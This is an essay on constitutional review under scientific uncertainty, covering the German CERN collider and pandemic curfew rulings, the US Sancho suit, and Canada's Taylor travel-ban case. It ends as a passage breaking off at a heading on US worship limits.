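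A German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN's particle collider, feared that the machine would create a miniature black hole that would swallow the Earth, perhaps within five years. She wanted Germany, one of CERN's 20 member states, to press for limiting the collider's energy to a level that older machines had already used, at least until someone had refuted the warning empirically. The collider had started at about 2 trillion electronvolts, and CERN planned to go up to 14 trillion. After the administrative courts refused her an emergency order in 2008, she went to the Constitutional Court.

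In its order of 18 February, the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) summarised why most scientists saw no danger. They had several arguments, each of which still works if the one before it fails:

1. It was not certain that the collider had enough energy to create black holes at all.
2. If it did, they would evaporate immediately, as Stephen Hawking's theory of radiation predicts.
3. If Hawking was wrong and they were stable, they would still do no damage. Cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the Earth's atmosphere without visible ill effects.
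4. White dwarfs and neutron stars could not exist if miniature black holes were able to destroy whole celestial bodies.

The last two arguments are the strongest because they rest on what astronomers can observe. The fourth also answers an objection to the third, which is that a black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while one made by two beams colliding head-on could be slow enough to stay. White dwarfs and neutron stars are so dense that they should stop even fast black holes, and these stars still exist.

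### What the state owes people who warn of disaster

The three judges who handled the complaint began with the state's duty to protect its citizens. Citizens cannot use this duty to demand that the state exclude every conceivable risk, and the state need not refute every warning by experiment (paragraph 10). A court can find a breach only if the authorities did nothing, or if their measures were wholly unsuitable or inadequate or fell far short of the aim of protection (paragraph 11).

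They then set out a sliding scale. The greater the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must act. An event of "apocalyptic" proportions must be practically impossible on the current state of science and technology before the state may accept it as a possible result of a scientific project (paragraph 12). Paragraphs 12 and 13 tie different duties to different kinds of evidence:

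| What the evidence shows | What the authorities must do |
|---|---|
| Reasonable doubt, within accepted science, about whether harm will occur | Make every effort to spot the danger early, so that they can counter it |
| Severe harm to many people, and an early sign that things are moving towards it | Protect them, even though nobody can prove that the harm will happen |
| A catastrophe that could come about in a way others can follow, and that scientists either discuss or cannot fully exclude | Take suitable precautions, or stop if the state itself takes part in creating the risk |
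| Only a hypothetical chain of causes, beyond any reasonable doubt of this kind | Nothing further, since this is residual risk |

On its own, the third row looks like a strong precautionary principle. It goes further than anything the EU courts required in the pesticide cases, and would even oblige the state to withdraw from its own research.

The judges applied a softer standard to basic research. Physicists who explore the unknown can never exclude every surprise, so the state may support them and accept the residual risk. But it must exhaust the available sources of knowledge and have experts analyse the danger (paragraph 14). Someone who goes to court over the state's failure to protect must first show that a danger exists, and a few isolated warnings are not enough (paragraph 15). Without some minimum standard, officials could not tell relevant warnings from "irrelevant hypothetical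 prophecies" (paragraph 16).

### Why her warning did not count

The woman accused the government of simply adopting the majority opinion. The judges answered that the government must consider every tenable scientific view but need not follow each one, and that courts cannot settle scientific controversies (paragraphs 18 to 20). The judges noted that the few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had yet refuted their models, which depended on many assumptions that nobody could assess. Most scientists who had looked at the question ruled out those assumptions and considered the scenarios refuted (paragraph 21). The government was entitled to rely on established science, even though all science remains open to correction (paragraph 22).

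Part of her own account attacked a theorem, presumably Hawking's, that the collider's safety did not depend on. She also brought in ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which she said nobody had published or even outlined. The judges wanted her to engage with the counterexamples and describe a causal chain that others could check independently, because otherwise anyone could stop any research project by inventing a prophecy to suit it. The news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the court as finding her unable to give a "coherent account" of how her fears would come true.

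She could not make up for this by pointing to the size of the disaster she feared. The judges contrasted her case with *Kalkar*, where everyone agreed that the reactor would contain deadly radioactive material and the dispute was about whether engineers could control it. In her case, the government denied that any danger existed. The judges declared the complaint inadmissible and left open whether Germany must protect people from an international organisation to which it belongs.

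### Testing the rules for consistency

A simple calculation shows why the judges needed the coherence requirement. Suppose the state has to act whenever the expected number of deaths exceeds a fixed level, and that a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten people just reaches it. The level is then 0.01 expected deaths. About seven billion people were alive in 2010, so for the end of the world the critical probability would be

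*0.01 ÷ 7,000,000,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹²*

or about one in 700 billion. The court used no such formula, but its sliding scale points in the same direction. No expert can promise that a safety argument is that reliable, because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is much greater. On the scale alone, nearly any warning about the end of the world would win.

The coherence requirement prevents this because courts apply it first. They consider the probability and size of a harm only once someone has explained how it could happen. This order is sensible because, if stories without a mechanism counted, someone could just as well claim that switching the collider off would destroy the Earth, and the state could not obey both warnings. But a danger nobody can yet explain does not necessarily have a probability of zero. The rule will let through some real dangers that scientists understand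 too late, and the main safeguard against them is the state's duty to investigate.

The wording of paragraph 13 is harder to defend. It requires precautions against catastrophes that scientists either discuss or cannot fully exclude. Some scientists were discussing this one, and elsewhere in the order the judges insisted that science never gives complete certainty, so a literal reading would have helped the woman. The order makes sense only if "discuss" means that the danger has survived serious criticism, and "exclude" means that experts have ruled it out for practical purposes. That standard is close to *Kalkar*'s practical reason and much less demanding than the wording suggests.

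The court's reasoning also gives great weight to the scientific majority. The judges did not ask whether physicists who wanted to use the collider were the best people to assess its safety. This weakness may not matter much here, since any competent astronomer can check the argument from white dwarfs, but it would matter more if only a machine's builders could assess its safety.

The collider order and the gene technology judgment are easier to reconcile, because in both the court left an uncertain forecast to the political branches. They were free to restrict modified crops and to take no action against the collider. The court considered the long-term effects of modified crops unresolved, whereas most physicists who had studied the black hole scenario thought they had refuted it. If parliament had voted to cap the collider's energy, the basic-risk reasoning might have helped its case, but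 parliament would have had to explain why it was limiting research over a danger that those physicists had dismissed.

### The American suit

In March 2008, before CERN switched the collider on, two other opponents sued the US Department of Energy in *Sancho v. Department of Energy*. They were Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer from Hawaii, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist (Zyga, 2010, *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*). They lost in 2008, and lost again in 2010 because they had not shown a "credible threat of harm". The US government was also the wrong defendant, since it did not control the collider.

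Both reasons fit the American rules on standing. A federal court hears a case only if the plaintiff can show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court order could remedy. The case therefore ended without a ruling on black holes, cosmic rays or how safe an experiment has to be.

The German judges could have disposed of the case in a similar way, because CERN is immune from lawsuits in its member states and Germany had only one of the 20 votes on its council. Instead, they explained what the state would owe citizens who brought a better warning, and later claimants can use that explanation even though this claimant lost. The American approach spares judges from writing about physics, but a court that finds a threat not credible has still formed some opinion of the science, and it need not say which safety arguments persuaded it.

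## Germany's pandemic curfew law of 2021

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed a national curfew in 2021, when COVID-19 was filling the country's intensive care wards. The danger was evident, and the uncertainty was mainly about how much a night-time curfew would slow the virus, which scientists could not say. The court upheld the curfew and explained in its order how far a legislature may rely on a forecast it cannot prove.

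### The federal emergency brake

Until April 2021 the German states set their own pandemic rules. The chancellor and the state premiers agreed on common measures at regular conferences, but the states interpreted and applied them differently. Parliament responded with a national law, which Germans called the "federal emergency brake". It came into force on 23 April.

Restrictions applied to a district if its count of new infections per 100,000 residents over seven days exceeded 100 on three consecutive days. They began two days after the third day, without any official having to order them. They ended two days after the district had stayed below 100 for five working days in a row. The scheme expired on 30 June at the latest.

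The press release *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions in the Fourth Act* (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021) summarises the two rules the court reviewed. Members of a household could meet only one other person, plus that person's children under 14. Everyone also had to stay at home from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. unless an exemption applied. People who broke either rule risked a fine.

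About a hundred complainants challenged the law in court. According to Lex-Atlas (2021), a research project on pandemic law, they included the parliamentary group of the liberal party FDP, which was about to join the government at the time of the judgment. One main objection was that a night curfew could achieve little because most people are at home then anyway. The law had expired by the time the court ruled on 19 November, but the judges decided the case because parliament might use such measures again.

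### What the experts could tell the court

The court sent written questions to scientific and medical bodies, and twelve of them answered. It asked where, how and at what times of day people infected each other. If nobody knew, it asked why the data were missing and how the country could get them. It also asked whether any other measure would work as well as reducing contacts, and whether the infection count was a good warning sign that hospitals would fill up.

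The Federal Constitutional Court's *Federal pandemic emergency brake I* (2021), the official English version of the order, reports broad agreement among experts that fewer contacts mean fewer infections, because the virus needs new people to infect. The experts also agreed that private gatherings accounted for a significant part of the rise in infections. But several of them stressed that they knew little about where and when people were infected, and they could not work out exactly how much each measure contributed. According to the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 2. Sitzung* (2021), an expert had similarly told members of parliament a week after the law passed that scientists knew under what circumstances infections happened but found it difficult to say where they did not.

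Nagel and Müller (2021), two modellers at the Technical University of Berlin, told the court in *Stellungnahme zu den Verfassungsbeschwerdeverfahren* that the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, reported the setting for only about 27% of infections. The other 73% might have followed a different pattern, since it may be easier to trace an infection to someone's own household than to a bus.

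They did have an estimate for the curfew. Their model predicted that without new measures each infected person would infect 1.4 others on average. Infections fall only if this number, called R, is below 1, so Germany needed to cut it by 0.4. An earlier simulation by their team had found that a curfew from 10 p.m. lowers R by 7%, which gives

*0.07 × 1.4 ≈ 0.1*

or about a quarter of the necessary cut. Nagel and Müller expected the curfew to work mainly on Friday and Saturday evenings. They also expected people to start visiting each other earlier in the day, and concluded that such a curfew was suitable only for short periods.

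The court took their answer as confirming what parliament had believed. However, an expert from the same team had already given parliament's health committee the figure of 0.1 before the vote, so the answer was not a second, independent estimate. The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research supported the reasoning behind the estimate, saying that a curfew could matter even though few people meet after 10 p.m., because it cuts short gatherings that begin earlier.

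### The evidence of danger

Parliament had much better evidence that hospitals were in trouble. The full German text of the order, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Bundesnotbremse I* (2021), gives these figures for the days around the law's adoption:

| Indicator | Figure |
|---|---|
| New infections per 100,000 residents in seven days, nationwide | 161 |
| Districts above the trigger of 100 | 345 of 412 |
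| COVID-19 patients in intensive care | 5,049 |
| New COVID-19 patients in intensive care since the previous day | 581 |
| Free intensive care beds | just under 2,000 |
| Residents with two vaccine doses | 6.9% |

Intensive care units had on average about one free bed each, and people with heart attacks needed those beds too. Hospitals almost everywhere were postponing less urgent operations. One study had found that at least 30% of COVID-19 patients in intensive care died. Experts disagreed about how the pandemic would develop, but nobody had produced reliable findings that the danger was small.

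The court wrote of exponential growth during the legislative process, although the Robert Koch Institute put R at about 1, which means that infections were roughly steady. Parliament still had reason to expect worse, since cases had risen in every age group over the previous weeks and the more infectious Alpha variant was spreading. But a stricter court might have asked for an explanation of the discrepancy.

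### When a forecast is good enough

The court began with a principle that favours the claimants. If a law seriously restricts rights, the state may not simply count uncertainty about the facts against the people who hold those rights. The curfew might have failed on this principle alone, because parliament could not show how much good it would do.

But the court then made an exception that covers most emergencies. If a law protects weighty constitutional interests and the legislature has limited means of finding out the facts, the judges ask only whether the legislature's forecast was defensible on the information available. This "tenability" review is the middle of three levels. At the loosest, judges look only for obvious errors, and at the strictest, they examine the substance of the forecast in full. The level depends on the subject, the interests at stake and how much the legislature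 could know.

The court's justification was democratic, in that the constitution makes parliament responsible for resolving conflicts between very important interests, even when the facts are unclear. Lex-Atlas adds a practical reason. Courts often know more than the legislature did because they rule later, but this court ruled within about half a year and could hardly claim to be better informed.

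The judges also assess a forecast by what the legislature could know when it acted. A law is not unsuitable from the start just because its forecast later proves wrong. Otherwise a parliament facing an epidemic would have to predict later scientific findings.

The curfew easily passed the suitability step, which requires only that a measure have a chance of helping. People have to cross public space to reach a party, so a ban on being outdoors at night would keep some guests away and send others home early. The police could enforce it without entering homes. Parliament's estimate that these benefits would outweigh any shift of gatherings from parks into homes was also tenable.

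### Why no milder measure was good enough

Uncertainty helped the state at the necessity step, as it did in the gene technology case. When experts cannot separate the effects of different measures, claimants can hardly show that a milder one would clearly be just as effective.

The court considered several alternatives. Vaccination could not protect enough people before the law expired. Masks and distancing reduce the risk of infection when people meet but do not remove it, and people follow such rules less reliably at home with friends. Police checks on private gatherings might have worked as well as a curfew, but officers would have had to enter people's homes. Limiting the restrictions to areas smaller than a district would have affected fewer people, but nobody had reliable evidence that this would contain a virus whose hotspots kept moving.

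The court was less convincing on workplaces. Some claimants wanted stricter rules there, and Nagel and Müller thought such rules were possible. They estimated that making employers choose between one person per room, working from home and masks throughout the day would lower R by 0.3, three times the effect of the curfew. The court answered that these rules would shift the burden to other people and so were not a milder means in the legal sense. It added that the experts could make no clear statements about how well different measures worked, although it relied on the same team's model when it assessed the curfew.

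The curfew may still have been necessary. A cut of 0.3 would have left R at 1.1, and the curfew would have lowered it by another 0.1, to about 1, so Parliament might reasonably have wanted both. But the example shows how hard it is for challengers to prove a measure unnecessary when they must identify an alternative that is equally effective and doesn't burden anyone else more.

### What the trigger, exemptions and expiry date contributed

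At the balancing stage, the court took the burden on residents seriously. The curfew covered nearly a third of the day and made it hard for people with jobs to see friends and relatives. The contact limits could isolate people who lived alone, and they could not make up the missed meetings later. The judges also considered all the restrictions together, because restrictions that are each tolerable can together impose too great a burden.

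The law survived this stage partly because of how parliament had designed it. The trigger confined the restrictions to districts with many infections and lifted them when the numbers fell. The court accepted infections as the measure because they rise about seven to ten days before hospital admissions, so a trigger based on full wards would have come too late. Residents could also look up the number, which the Robert Koch Institute published every day.

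The exact infection threshold of 100 was harder to justify. Parliament thought that above this level health offices could no longer trace infected people's contacts, which matched the offices' experience earlier in the pandemic. It also took account of the Alpha variant, which was affecting more young, unvaccinated people and keeping patients in hospital longer. The court found the threshold tenable because few people had been vaccinated. In a mostly vaccinated population, the same number of infections would presumably lead to fewer hospital admissions, and parliament would need new reasons for the threshold.

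The court also treated the automatic trigger as a drawback of the law, because it applied to everyone in a district regardless of their circumstances and people could not escape it by taking their own precautions.

Exemptions softened the curfew. People could go out at night to work, deal with an emergency, care for someone who urgently needed help, hand over a child to the other parent or look after animals. They could also exercise alone until midnight. A general clause covered other reasons of similar weight, which gave the authorities and courts some room to deal with cases parliament had not foreseen.

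Another clause let the government exempt vaccinated and recovered people once scientists knew more about whether these people could infect others. The government used it on 8 May, about two weeks after the law came into force. The court gave this clause considerable weight. It was one reason parliament could include vaccinated people at first and did not have to weigh the contact limits again as more people got their second dose.

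The expiry date limited the restrictions to about two months, but no district was under them for that long, and from 11 June they applied nowhere. The court held that a limit on freedom generally weighs less the shorter it lasts. The modellers' doubts about long curfews also support a short duration, because a measure should not stay in force for long if people gradually learn to avoid it.

### How long an old forecast lasts

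Under tenability review, the court also required the legislature to improve its knowledge, so that it could not rely on one uncertain forecast forever. The longer a law based on an uncertain forecast remains in force, the less the legislature may rely on that forecast if it could have obtained better findings. A law that was constitutional at first can therefore become unconstitutional for the future.

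If parliament had renewed the curfew every two months for two years without studying whether it worked, its April 2021 forecast would no longer have been enough to justify the curfew, even though the forecast was reasonable when it was made. But if better evidence had been impossible to get, the passage of time alone would not have made the forecast insufficient.

The court applied the duty leniently. It noted that the law made the Robert Koch Institute responsible for collecting and evaluating data, and saw no sign that this arrangement had failed during the two months in question. It did not count the lack of data on where people caught the virus as a failure, although the pandemic had lasted more than a year. A Bundestag paper records the criticism that Germany had no national public health research plan, which the country needed to base crisis decisions on better knowledge.

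Better data might have been hard to get. Nagel and Müller suggested letting users of Germany's coronavirus warning app volunteer to have their movements tracked. But the app could trace an infection only if both people took part. If 10% of the population volunteered, it would capture

*0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01*

or 1% of infections. A compulsory app would have revealed far more, but Germany had decided against one to protect privacy. It is therefore unclear what a legislature "could" have found out if the best way to test one restriction is to impose another. The court also left open whether it would demand better evidence in a prolonged pandemic.

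### Whether anything is untenable in a crisis

Critics can fairly object that almost any measure passes such a test in an emergency. A government facing a deadly virus can always name a weighty interest, and early in a crisis it always lacks data. The court then requires only a defensible forecast, while claimants must show that an alternative would clearly work as well as the government's measure, when nobody can measure how well either works. According to Lex-Atlas, the decision's main political signal is the wide margin it gives parliament in a crisis. Lex-Atlas also notes that many people, including members of the incoming government, had hoped for stricter limits.

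In the court's defence, parliament had supported the curfew with daily hospital figures, expert hearings, an explanation of how it would reduce infections and a rough estimate of its effect. The order also ends with a warning that extensive curfews are possible only in situations of "extreme danger". Lex-Atlas points out that about 80% of adults were vaccinated by the time of the judgment, which might have changed the result for a new curfew.

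These replies answer only part of the objection. The court checked carefully whether the danger was real and whether the curfew could plausibly help, but it had little way to tell whether the curfew helped enough to justify its burdens. An estimated cut of 0.1 was sufficient, but it is hard to tell from the order whether 0.02 would have been.

A ruling on an earlier curfew shows that governments can lose even under a lenient standard. In March 2020, Bavaria ordered people to stay at home at all hours unless they had a good reason to leave. Exercise counted as a good reason, but sitting alone on a park bench did not. In November 2022 the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for most disputes with public authorities, held that the order was disproportionate. Bavaria could have limited contacts instead, and it had not plausibly explained what it would gain by also stopping people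 from spending time outdoors alone or with their own household. On the same day the court upheld limits on contacts in Saxony.

Bavaria's ban was harder to justify than Parliament's curfew because it was less clearly linked to the danger. Scientists knew less about the virus in March 2020 than in April 2021, which suggests that uncertainty alone was not enough to justify a restriction. Parliament could explain how a night-time curfew would break up parties in people's homes, but Bavaria's ban applied even to a person sitting alone on a bench, who could not infect anyone there. Bavaria might have replied that people on benches attract company, but a limit on contacts would have addressed that risk directly.

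## Canada: Newfoundland's travel ban, 2020 to 2026

Newfoundland and Labrador also restricted movement early in the pandemic, but its rule targeted non-residents. From 4 May 2020, most of them could enter only with the province's permission. The challenge to this ban took almost six years to reach a final ruling. According to York University's *Travel Bans in Taylor v Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026), it was the first constitutional challenge to a COVID-19 emergency measure that the Supreme Court of Canada heard.

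### A daughter refused entry

Kimberley Taylor, who grew up in St. John's, Newfoundland, was living in Nova Scotia when her mother died suddenly in St. John's on 5 May 2020, the day after the ban began. Taylor asked for an exemption and arranged to isolate for 14 days on arrival. Her family and the funeral director agreed to hold the burial after that. On 8 May the province refused her request without giving reasons. She asked again on 14 May, and two days later the province let her in, again without giving reasons. These dates come from the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Factum* (2024), the written argument that the association and Taylor submitted to the Supreme Court.

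The province's Chief Medical Officer of Health, Janice Fitzgerald, had issued the ban under a 2018 public health act. The act let her restrict travel during a declared emergency, but no more than the circumstances reasonably required. Her orders admitted residents; asymptomatic workers and others whom a separate order exempted from self-isolation; and people in extenuating circumstances if she approved them in advance. Students returning from schools elsewhere could apply for approval, and so could people visiting critically or terminally ill relatives, but Taylor's mother had already died.

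Taylor and the association sued on 20 May. They argued, among other things, that the ban breached section 6 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects the right to move. Justice Donald Burrage heard the case that August in the Supreme Court of Newfoundland and Labrador, a trial court. He agreed that the ban limited Taylor's right, so the province had to justify the limit.

### The Oakes test

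Section 1 of the Charter allows only limits on rights that the state can show to be "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society". The Supreme Court of Canada interpreted this phrase in *R v Oakes* (1986). Police had found David Oakes with a small amount of hashish oil, and a federal law presumed that anyone who possessed a drug meant to sell it unless they proved otherwise. The court struck down the presumption because having a small amount of a drug does not suggest that someone means to sell it.

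The Oakes test is close to the European proportionality test. Burrage applied its four steps to the travel ban in his judgment of 17 September 2020:

| Step | What the government must show | What Burrage found |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing and substantial objective | The aim is important enough to justify limiting a right | The ban protected people from illness and death caused by travellers importing the virus |
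| Rational connection | There is good reason to expect the rule to advance that aim | Modelling showed that the ban would greatly reduce infections |
| Minimal impairment | The rule limits the right as little as is reasonably possible | Self-isolation, testing and contact tracing would not work as well, even together |
| Proportionate effects | The rule's benefits outweigh its harm | The benefit to the whole population outweighed the anguish of people like Taylor |

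The word "reasonably" in the third step is important because a lawyer with hindsight can nearly always think of a slightly milder rule that would have worked almost as well. Labelle Eastaugh explains that a strict reading might therefore prevent governments from justifying any measure, so the Supreme Court tells judges to give them some leeway.

### From cogent evidence to a reasoned apprehension of harm

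*Oakes* also said the government would generally need "cogent and persuasive" evidence, which is hard to provide when nobody can measure the harm. In *R v Butler* (1992), a case about violent and degrading pornography, social scientists disagreed about whether such material makes men more likely to harm women. The Supreme Court held that Parliament could act on a "reasoned apprehension of harm" without scientific proof. The court took the same approach in *Harper v Canada* (2004) to limits on what private groups may spend on advertising during elections.

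*Thomson Newspapers v Canada* (1998) shows that an apprehension of harm is not always enough to justify a law. A federal law banned the publication of new opinion polls in the last three days of an election campaign, because the government feared that an inaccurate poll might mislead voters when it was too late for anyone to correct it. This could happen, but the majority struck down the law for two reasons. First, voters see many polls during a campaign and can compare them, and the government had little evidence that inaccurate ones had misled many people. Second, the law suppressed good polls along with bad ones, although the government could have made publishers disclose how the polls were conducted.

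*Thomson Newspapers* also brought together the factors that help judges decide how much proof to demand: the nature of the harm and whether it can be measured, the vulnerability of the people at risk, the public's fears, and the nature of the restricted activity. According to Hopkins in *Taylor v Newfoundland and Labrador*, Burrage considered all of these in Taylor's case. The province was in a stronger position than the defenders of the poll ban, because the virus was already killing people and Burrage thought the local population was particularly vulnerable to it.

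The reasoned apprehension standard is roughly comparable to the EU courts' rule against purely hypothetical risks, since both exclude conjecture but accept incomplete evidence. Canadian judges are more willing to fill gaps in the evidence with logic and common sense, whereas the EU courts expect a scientific assessment first.

### The model at trial

The province's most important evidence on effectiveness came from the epidemiologist Proton Rahman, whose group had simulated the ban's effects. One scenario kept the ban in place and assumed that 1,000 exempt non-residents entered each week. The other assumed that non-residents travelled to the province at their usual rate. Infections in the second scenario were 20 times as high, reports Pierrynowski, in *Supreme Court of Newfoundland and Labrador dismisses Constitutional Challenge to Travel Restriction*. Put the other way round, the ban prevented

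*1 − 1/20 = 0.95*

or 95% of the infections that normal travel would have led to in the model.

Taylor's side did not offer a competing model. *Travel restrictions*, a newspaper column by the lawyer Kootnekoff, quotes Burrage's observation that nobody had produced evidence against Rahman's conclusion or method. Burrage therefore had little reason to doubt the figure, and CKOM reported that he called the province's evidence of the ban's effectiveness "compelling". The German judges who reviewed the curfew had sent their own questions to scientific bodies, but a Canadian trial judge depends much more on the parties. A model can therefore go untested if the claimant has no expert to examine it.

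Kootnekoff quotes later criticism of the model, made outside court, by another lawyer, Edward Conway. He identified it as a SEIRS model, in which people are susceptible to the virus, then exposed, infectious, recovered, and eventually susceptible again. Conway mocked the judge for trusting it and said that similar models had predicted vastly more deaths than occurred. His claim is a reason to ask how Rahman's model had performed on earlier data, but in the passages Kootnekoff quotes, Conway doesn't name any assumption that was wrong for Newfoundland.

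Rahman also wrote a paper on the same question, *Modelling the impact of travel restrictions on COVID-19 cases* (Hurford, Rahman and Loredo-Osti, 2020), with two colleagues at Memorial University in St. John's. They archived all their data and code, so other researchers can check the work. They posted the paper only after the August hearing, and it is separate from the evidence Burrage had.

The comparison that Pierrynowski reports is good evidence of a rational connection, because it suggests that fewer visitors would mean far fewer infections. It is weaker evidence of minimal impairment, because Taylor wanted the province to admit people who would isolate themselves, not to return to normal travel. Comparing the ban with normal travel doesn't show how much worse her alternative would have been than the ban.

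### Whether self-isolation would have been enough

Taylor's lawyers proposed two milder alternatives to the ban. The province could rely on the 14 days of self-isolation it had already required before the ban, or it could turn away only people travelling for purposes such as tourism and recreation, as the federal government had done. They argued that the province's own evidence showed that both were effective.

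Fitzgerald answered that some people would break self-isolation. The evidence suggested that few would, so the ban's advantage looked small. But Labelle Eastaugh points out that the province could realistically hope at the time to suppress the virus more or less completely, at least for a while, if new outbreaks were rare enough, so even a few careless visitors could matter a great deal.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 10,000 visitors arrive each week, one in 2,000 is infected, and one in 20 breaks isolation. The number of infected visitors mixing with residents each week is

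*10,000 × 1/2,000 × 1/20 = 0.25*

or one every four weeks. If a ban cuts the number of visitors to 1,000, the province gets one every 40 weeks. If it admits all 10,000 but enforces isolation better, so that only one in 100 breaks it, the figure is one every 20 weeks.

Whether enforced isolation is an adequate substitute therefore depends on how many imported cases the province is prepared to accept. One case every 20 weeks may be acceptable if the aim is to keep hospitals from filling up, but not if the aim is to keep the virus out. Burrage had defined the aim as protecting people from illness and death from imported cases, which doesn't establish how many cases are acceptable. Taylor's lawyers attacked this definition as too broad and said that, on Fitzgerald's own evidence, the real purpose was to keep out tourists and seasonal vacationers. On that view, the ban went further than its purpose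 required because it also kept out a grieving daughter.

Another difficulty is that the exemptions let some workers enter without isolating at all, while Taylor had offered to isolate for two weeks. The province could reasonably reply that it needed the workers and that every extra visitor added to the risk. But that reply depends on the value of the journey as well as the danger of infection, and many people would think a mother's funeral important too.

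Burrage did not try to calculate any of this. He treated the choice as a medical decision that courts lack the expertise to second-guess, and he considered the precautionary principle the essence of the public health response. He concluded that Taylor's right "must give way to the common good".

### The Supreme Court rejects a separate principle

The province had lifted its travel restrictions by early 2022, before the Court of Appeal heard the case. In 2023 that court declined to rule because the dispute no longer had any practical effect, although both sides wanted a decision. The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake. If courts always took the Court of Appeal's approach, a government could avoid a ruling on most emergency rules because they are short-lived.

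On 13 February 2026, all nine justices of the Supreme Court of Canada found that the ban had limited Taylor's right to move and that the limit was justified. The court's *Judgment on Appeal* (2026) changed the trial judge's order only to recognise a broader breach of section 6.

The province and governments across Canada had also asked the court to make the precautionary principle part of the Oakes test, so that judges would defer more to a government facing serious harm and uncertain science. The five-judge majority refused. *Extreme circumstances call for extreme measures* (2026), the law firm BLG's summary of the judgment, explains that the majority saw no need for a separate principle because the Oakes test is flexible enough to take account of the same concerns. The test already gives governments considerable deference on complex policy, including where the scientific evidence is inconclusive.

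Anaïs Bussières McNicoll of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association welcomed this answer in National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Newfoundland and Labrador’s COVID-era restrictions*, saying that the deference owed to governments is not infinite. Governments kept most of what they needed, because a court can still uphold a rule on incomplete evidence. But they can no longer justify a rule by citing "precaution" alone, and must still show what they feared, why the rule would help and why a milder one would not be enough.

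In *Di Cienzo*, a 2020 Ontario case, the province relied on the precautionary principle to defend rules that prevented anyone with only one eye from meeting the vision requirements for a driver's licence. According to Labelle Eastaugh, the court accepted that Ontario could act before harm occurred but still found the blanket exclusion unjustified.

### Tailoring, local vulnerability and hindsight

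The majority, in an opinion by Justices Karakatsanis and Martin, started from the position that travel bans will generally be unjustifiable. Newfoundland's was an exception because it was part of a comprehensive response to an extraordinary crisis and the province had "carefully tailored" it. BLG reports that the majority judged the tailoring in light of how vulnerable the population and the health system were. The more damage one outbreak could do, the more reason the province had to stop travellers at the border instead of relying on them to isolate.

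Local facts also limit how far other governments can rely on the ruling. Justice Rowe stressed that most visitors to an island must arrive through a few ports and airports. Officials could therefore maintain a "cordon sanitaire", a barrier against infection, which he said would be impossible in most of Canada. Newfoundland is an island, although the province also includes Labrador on the mainland. British Columbia, which has long land borders, considered a similar ban in January 2021 but dropped it after taking legal advice. Hopkins thinks British Columbia might have struggled to produce enough evidence to justify a ban.

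The majority repeatedly warned against judging crisis decisions with hindsight. In the spring of 2020, cases and deaths were rising, and officials had to decide quickly with little firm medical evidence. The majority wrote that these circumstances "entitled Newfoundland and Labrador to act as it did". The German curfew judgment applied much the same rule about hindsight, but Germany's parliament had a year of experience with the virus and its own estimate of the curfew's effect on infections. Fitzgerald had less than two months' experience when she signed the order. The Canadian ruling is therefore more useful than the German one to a government that has to act early, provided the danger is as plain as it was in 2020.

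The partial dissents differed from the majority on which part of section 6 protects the right to travel between provinces. The majority found the right in both section 6(1), which protects the right to enter, remain in and leave Canada, and section 6(2), which protects the right to live and work in any province. Justices Kasirer and Jamal, with Chief Justice Wagner, found it only in section 6(2), and Rowe found it only in section 6(1). According to *Taylor v. Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026), a summary by Supreme Court of Canada staff, Rowe would have dismissed the appeal altogether. None of the four would have struck down the ban.

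### How far the court met Labelle Eastaugh's criticism

Labelle Eastaugh published his criticism of the pandemic rulings in 2025, while the appeal was pending, and used Burrage's judgment as his main example. He accepted that early restrictions were easy to justify and did not think the ban was obviously wrong. But he argued that the precautionary principle added nothing to the justification and hid the choice the government had made.

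He found very little support for the principle in the evidence. Only one expert witness, Brenda Wilson, mentioned it by name, in a short affidavit that did not discuss the controversy over it. Fitzgerald, who made the decision, described a more careful approach in which she would act in proportion to the threat and might replace early measures as better evidence arrived. In Labelle Eastaugh's view, she had estimated the likely consequences as well as she could and decided that milder measures were too risky, and the court should have examined that decision on its merits. Instead, Burrage assumed that precaution required the greatest possible reduction in infections, which ruled out every milder measure before he had compared them.

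Labelle Eastaugh also considered it incoherent to defer to doctors on precaution. Doctors can estimate how many infections a ban would prevent, but when the scientific evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on how much risk society should tolerate, which is a political question.

The Supreme Court met his central demand when it refused to treat precaution as a separate justification. The refusal matters because courts in Ontario, British Columbia and Saskatchewan had cited Burrage's handling of section 1 with approval. The majority also said that courts owe deference on complex policy issues, which brought it closer to his view that the choice is political.

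It did less to address his complaint that the government never specified the level of protection it wanted. According to BLG's summary, the majority accepted the aim of preventing illness and death from the virus that travellers brought in and spread, which is almost as general as Burrage's version. A province that wants to eliminate a virus and one that wants to halve infections could both describe their aims that way, yet they would need very different rules. Unless the government states its target, a judge can hardly tell whether a milder rule would have met it.

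His other worry was that emergency reasoning would continue after the emergency had ended. In January 2022 his own province, New Brunswick, brought back lockdown measures to cut contacts by 30% and keep hospitalisations at about 150 instead of 220. By then many people had some immunity, treatments were available, and the official reason had shifted from preventing infections to coping with staff shortages in hospitals. He doubts that people would have accepted such measures for an equally deadly new strain of influenza.

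The Supreme Court did not have to resolve this problem, because Taylor filed her challenge 16 days after the ban took effect. The Court's warning against hindsight would only partly protect a later renewal. If a government renews a rule after a year, it can fairly ask judges to disregard scientific findings made after the renewal, but it still has to account for what scientists learned during that first year.

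## The United States: limits on worship during the pandemic

In May 2020 the U.S. Supreme Court let California limit attendance at religious services, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials need room to act while the science is uncertain. Less than eleven months later the court blocked California's limit on prayer meetings in private homes, because the state had not shown that they were more dangerous than activities such as visiting a hair salon. Uncertainty about how the virus spread now counted against the state.

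### The smallpox precedent

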